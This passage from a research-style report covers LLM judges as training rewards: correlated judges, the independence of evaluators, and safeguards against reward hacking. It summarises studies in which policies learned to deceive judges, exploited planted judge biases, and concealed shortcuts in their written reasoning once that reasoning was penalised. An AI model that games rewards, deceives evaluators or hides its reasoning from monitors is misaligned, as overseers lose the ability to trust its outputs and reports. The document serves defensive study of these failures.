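3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as distortions.
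4. It combines the scores using weights derived from the quality factor.

The third step is the weak point. If a preference for length affects the scores more than soundness does, the method will treat length as quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated items to check which factor reflects soundness and which reflects length.

The CARE experiments used 11 to 20 small models as judges. The largest reported improvement was a 26.8 percent reduction in error compared with majority vote, on one set of chatbot replies. Compared with plain averaging, the reduction on that set was about 9 percent. CARE has two versions for yes-or-no labels and preferences, and on one dataset they were right 54.3 and 69.5 percent of the time. A developer without correct labels to check against might not know which version to trust.

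### Why Kohli found so little improvement

Kohli reports that two established methods, Dawid-Skene and weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither method models dependence, so this doesn't contradict the Ising and CARE results. Kohli also tried weights based on the error correlations, which closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit but did not test them.

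The percentages also measure different things. The best result behind the 11 percent figure is Dawid-Skene's on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent. That gain closes about a tenth of the gap to independent judges and removes about 7 percent of the panel's errors. On the relevance task, the Ising model removed about half of the errors left by the weighted vote, but the researchers don't report how independent judges would have done. The main results for CARE and the Ising models leave out the best single judge, which beat every method of combining votes on three of Kohli's four datasets.

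An effective number of two describes an equally weighted average of the judges' votes. A method that models the dependence between judges may do better, because it can use the pattern of agreement as well as the number of votes. But the votes on sound solutions must differ in some way from the votes on flawed ones. If the judges all accept a persuasive false proof exactly as they accept a sound one, their votes can't reveal the flaw.

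### Where more independence could come from

An evaluator with different information can notice an error that the others could not see. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which eight model-generated answers agreed. Between 13.4 and 22.3 percent of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each answer and asked the model again. This changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers.

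A change of answer is therefore a good reason to consult an expert. Suppose 20 percent of unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence changes 20 percent of those and 4 percent of the right ones. Of 1,000 unanimous answers, 40 wrong ones and 32 right ones would change. An expert who reviewed only these 72 would find that more than half were originally wrong, but would miss the other 160 wrong answers.

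Tools can help in the same way. A program that recalculates a sum will reject a wrong total however persuasive the explanation is, and a proof checker will reject a formal proof with an invalid step. But a language model that translates the argument into formal language may repair the flaw without reporting it, or prove a different statement, so someone still has to compare the translation with the original.

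Evaluators of different model types are not necessarily independent of each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. One decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them.

People can catch errors that models share. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose what was going wrong for students in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) more than with the final human labels (0.52 to 0.60). A developer who looked only at the models' agreement would have overestimated their accuracy. The human raters initially agreed with each other less than the models did, so one person's label isn't a perfect standard.

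Evaluators should also give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, because a verdict written after reading another may copy it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives indirect evidence of this risk. In its experiments, a strong model answers a programming or logic problem, and a critic reads the answer and decides whether it agrees before any debate begins. The two then argue for two rounds, and within each round neither sees what the other is writing. A weaker model reads everything and judges whether the answer is right. For comparison, the weaker model also judges answers after reading only the strong model's defence.

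The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on right and wrong answers. The critic improved this score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The score did not change reliably for the other two pairs. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

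In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges did less checking of their own once they could read a critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20b had checked the answer in 67–82 percent without a critic and in 16–31 percent with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67 percent to 25–53 percent. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's after the judge read the critic's opinion. The judge had become more accurate, but its verdict and the critic's aren't two independent votes.

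Longer debates did not help. For the successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening agreed with judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own answer did not close the gap either.

Elasky and colleagues did not test whether recording the judge's verdict first would keep it independent. A developer could test this by saving every evaluator's verdict and reasons before sharing them, then letting the evaluators check one another's objections and revise their verdicts. The error correlation should be calculated from the first verdicts. Comparing the first and revised verdicts would show how many mistakes the discussion corrected and how many it spread.

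## Using critic scores as a training reward

A critic's TPR and TNR are measured on solutions from models that weren't trained to raise its score. Once that score becomes a reward, the model being trained (the policy) produces more of whatever scores well, including flawed solutions that the critic accepts. The same critic can therefore become much less reliable as training goes on.

### How training finds the critic's errors

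Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, 49 percent have ordinary flaws, and 1 percent have a rare flaw that the critic always misses. The critic accepts 92 percent of the sound solutions and 18 percent of those with ordinary flaws, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.80. A calibration set with 100 flawed solutions would contain only about two with the rare flaw.

Now suppose each round of training changes the share of each kind of solution in proportion to how often the critic accepts it.

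| Round | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Rare flaw | Critic accepts | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 56% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 80% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 97% | Under 1% | 3% | 92% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 93% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 97% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99.9% | 0.00 |

The first four rounds go well. The flaws that the critic can catch almost disappear, which leaves few flawed solutions but makes the TNR collapse. After that, the rare flaw slowly takes over, because the critic accepts it 100 percent of the time and accepts sound work only 92 percent of the time. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement throughout.

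Real training is less regular, and a model may never find the rare flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often a model finds such flaws by planting known ones. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever a second judge detected a particular feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one planted bias in each run.

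The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Exploitation tended to start sooner when the favoured feature was relatively common in good answers early in training. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. A plausible explanation is that rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

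### Similar test scores, different training results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts how useful it will be in training. They treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score replies to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, using about 164,000 of these scores.

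Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned before scoring, and most of these learned first by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on its scores. The researchers used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' replies to 1,000 new requests.

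The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 test examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
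| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | Became high |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | Became high |

A developer choosing the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the second, and training against it led to reward hacking. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point on the test but had very different effects. Larger score-only judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. In nearly every case, the judge used in training eventually gave its policy almost the maximum score, so that score was uninformative.

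The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found that it consistently produced text that deceived judges instead of doing what users had asked. The gold-standard judge still gave these outputs high scores, even after several revisions of its instructions to target the deception.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares replies, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters won 89.6 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. On the benchmark's harder general requests it scored 39.1 percent, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of replies scored 86.2 percent.

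The reasoning judges therefore didn't prevent reward hacking, since the resulting policies fooled both the judge used in training and the gold-standard judge. A judge trained on another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can also fool the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1's reasoning was not in the training data.

The result came from small policies and 2025 judges, and stronger judges may recognise this deception. The policies trained from two other base models also scored lower on the benchmark. But the result undermines a common way of showing that a new critic works. For example, Wang and colleagues at Qwen report that a policy trained with their critic, which had learned to match human reasons, improved by 7 percent on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2. The improvement may be real, but a higher score can't show that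 unless someone also reads the outputs.

### When training penalises what a model writes down

If a critic scores a model's reasoning, the model can raise its reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example Google found in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The fullest account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

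During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

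In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs.

The same thing could happen with a critic that scores soundness. Suppose a model working on the paint problem writes, "I can't remember whether the formula has a factor of one half, so I'll leave it out." A critic can easily penalize that admission. The model could then raise its score by learning the formula, or by deleting the admission and confidently stating the wrong formula. A good critic would still catch the error here, but in a harder problem the admission might be the only visible sign of it.

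Scoring only the finished argument, and not the working text before it, is safer. A missing step is a fault in a finished proof, so a model can't gain much by hiding a gap from a careful critic. DeepSeekMath-V2's critic, for instance, scores proofs that the model presents as its answer. The working text isn't meant to convince a reader, and it is better evidence of what the model did if training doesn't reward it for looking good. Google likewise gives the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

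Scoring only the final answer can give a model less detailed feedback than scoring each step of its reasoning. It also may not fully protect the reasoning from the effects of training, since the same model writes both parts and habits learned in one could spread to the other.

### Does an ensemble of critics prevent reward hacking?

When several critics supply the reward, a policy gains less from fooling one of them. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles of reward models were an effective defence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences instead of machine-made labels and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, particularly when their members already differed before being trained as reward models. But they failed to prevent several real hacks because every member made the same mistake.

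*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results mathematically. If the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on an ensemble of *n* members approaches the best achievable result as *n* grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many members. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the policy that scores best on the biased average.

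The amount of searching matters too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple case where a model writes *K* answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. Suppose the error in that average follows a normal distribution with variance *v*. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2*v* ln *K*)

plus any constant error that affects every answer to the problem equally. A constant error doesn't change which answer wins.

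The previous section had an example in which the error variance was 4.00 for one evaluator, 1.87 for nine and 1.6 for an unlimited number. If all of that error varies between answers to the same problem, the formula gives these limits, in points on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Answers to choose from | One evaluator | Nine evaluators | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

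Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 32 nearly cancels the benefit of having nine evaluators instead of one. These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement may be much smaller.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on 120 school mathematics problems, using 32 candidate answers per problem from a very small model. Compared with using a typical single judge, averaging the scores of five judges reduced the overstatement and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). The answer chosen by averaging was still correct for only 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct candidate. Using the lowest of the five scores, a strict rule similar to unanimity, was not reliably better.

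Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the most direct test of critic scores as a training reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly matching a model trained on the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the problems.

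They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse occurred. Averaging logarithms gives a single low score a lot of influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31. The policy still found forms of reasoning that most evaluators scored highly.

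These evaluators were small, and one was changing along with the policy. A panel of much stronger critics might take longer to fool. But the experiments consistently show that an ensemble removes rewards for fooling one evaluator and leaves rewards for fooling them all. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't show how much the policy gains by fooling every evaluator, since a two-point error they all share looks the same as an answer that is two points better.

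### Safeguards

Retraining the critic on the policy's latest outputs can teach it about flaws that were rare when the developer calibrated it. WebRL, which trains agents to use websites, does this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) says this retraining reduces the mismatch that policies exploit, but describes the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem. Kimi K2 also updates its critic during training, but there is no published comparison with a fixed critic.

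Updating a critic helps only if the update adds new information about which outputs are good. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, an evaluator that changed along with the policy did about as well as a frozen copy. The policy learned to fool the changing evaluator, which had received no labels for the new outputs. A developer who retrains a critic on its own verdicts could likewise reinforce its mistakes.

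Known answers can provide that information. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10 percent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. Persuasive but wrong answers fail on those problems, and because the reward is a logarithm, one confident "No" lowers the reward far more than a confident "Yes" can raise it. That may explain why so few known answers were enough. All the problems were of the same kind, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether known answers in mathematics would stop the trained model from persuading a critic to accept unsound policy analysis or legal arguments.

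Another safeguard is to keep one or more evaluators out of training and compare their scores with the reward. In the Meta and Yale study, this exposed the policies that hacked the score-only judges, because they scored well in training but badly with the gold-standard judge. It didn't expose the policies that had learned to deceive both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. A gap between the two scores is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a policy may be hacking the reward even when there is no gap.

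The outside judges need to be as different as possible from the critics and from each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where answers that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other. With only one outside judge, that judge's random errors look like an error shared by all the critics, as do mistakes in reference labels. Where the task allows it, a program that checks answers makes a better second reference than another language model.

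On open-ended work, the most convincing safeguard is for people to read the outputs. That is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their highest-scoring policies were doing after two strong judges had missed it. Audits have to continue throughout training, since the flaws that matter may be too rare to find at the start. In the example that opens this section, a random sample of 50 solutions has a 39 percent chance of containing the rare flaw before training and a 99 percent chance at round 20. Experts should include high-scoring solutions in the sample, because successful hacks score highly. Developers can then use the experts' labels to retrain the critic.

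A developer can also stop training early. Stopping at round 4 in the example would have left 97 percent of solutions sound. But the critic's acceptance rate doesn't show that round 4 is the right place to stop, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality. Rentschler and Roberts could avoid the collapse by stopping when accuracy on known answers peaked, although this did not fix the evaluator's weakness. There is also no standard number of steps that is safe. The planted biases took between 68 and 478 steps to emerge, while the deceptive policies' scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

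Instead of stopping early, a developer can add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's outputs become less like the original model's. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did not stop policies from hacking their score-only judges. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that it prevented excessive hacking of a small judge on school mathematics. The two studies used different tasks, models and training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

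The same paper reports that gradient regularization improved final accuracy. This method steers training away from places where a small change to the model would change its reward sharply. With it, a weaker judge could produce results as good as a stronger judge did without it. The gradients also grew when hacking began, which could serve as a warning that needs no labels. But according to the paper, the warning can fail, and the method can even encourage hacking, if a critic gives high scores to a broad range of bad outputs. The policy can then change a great deal with little change in reward, so the gradients stay small.
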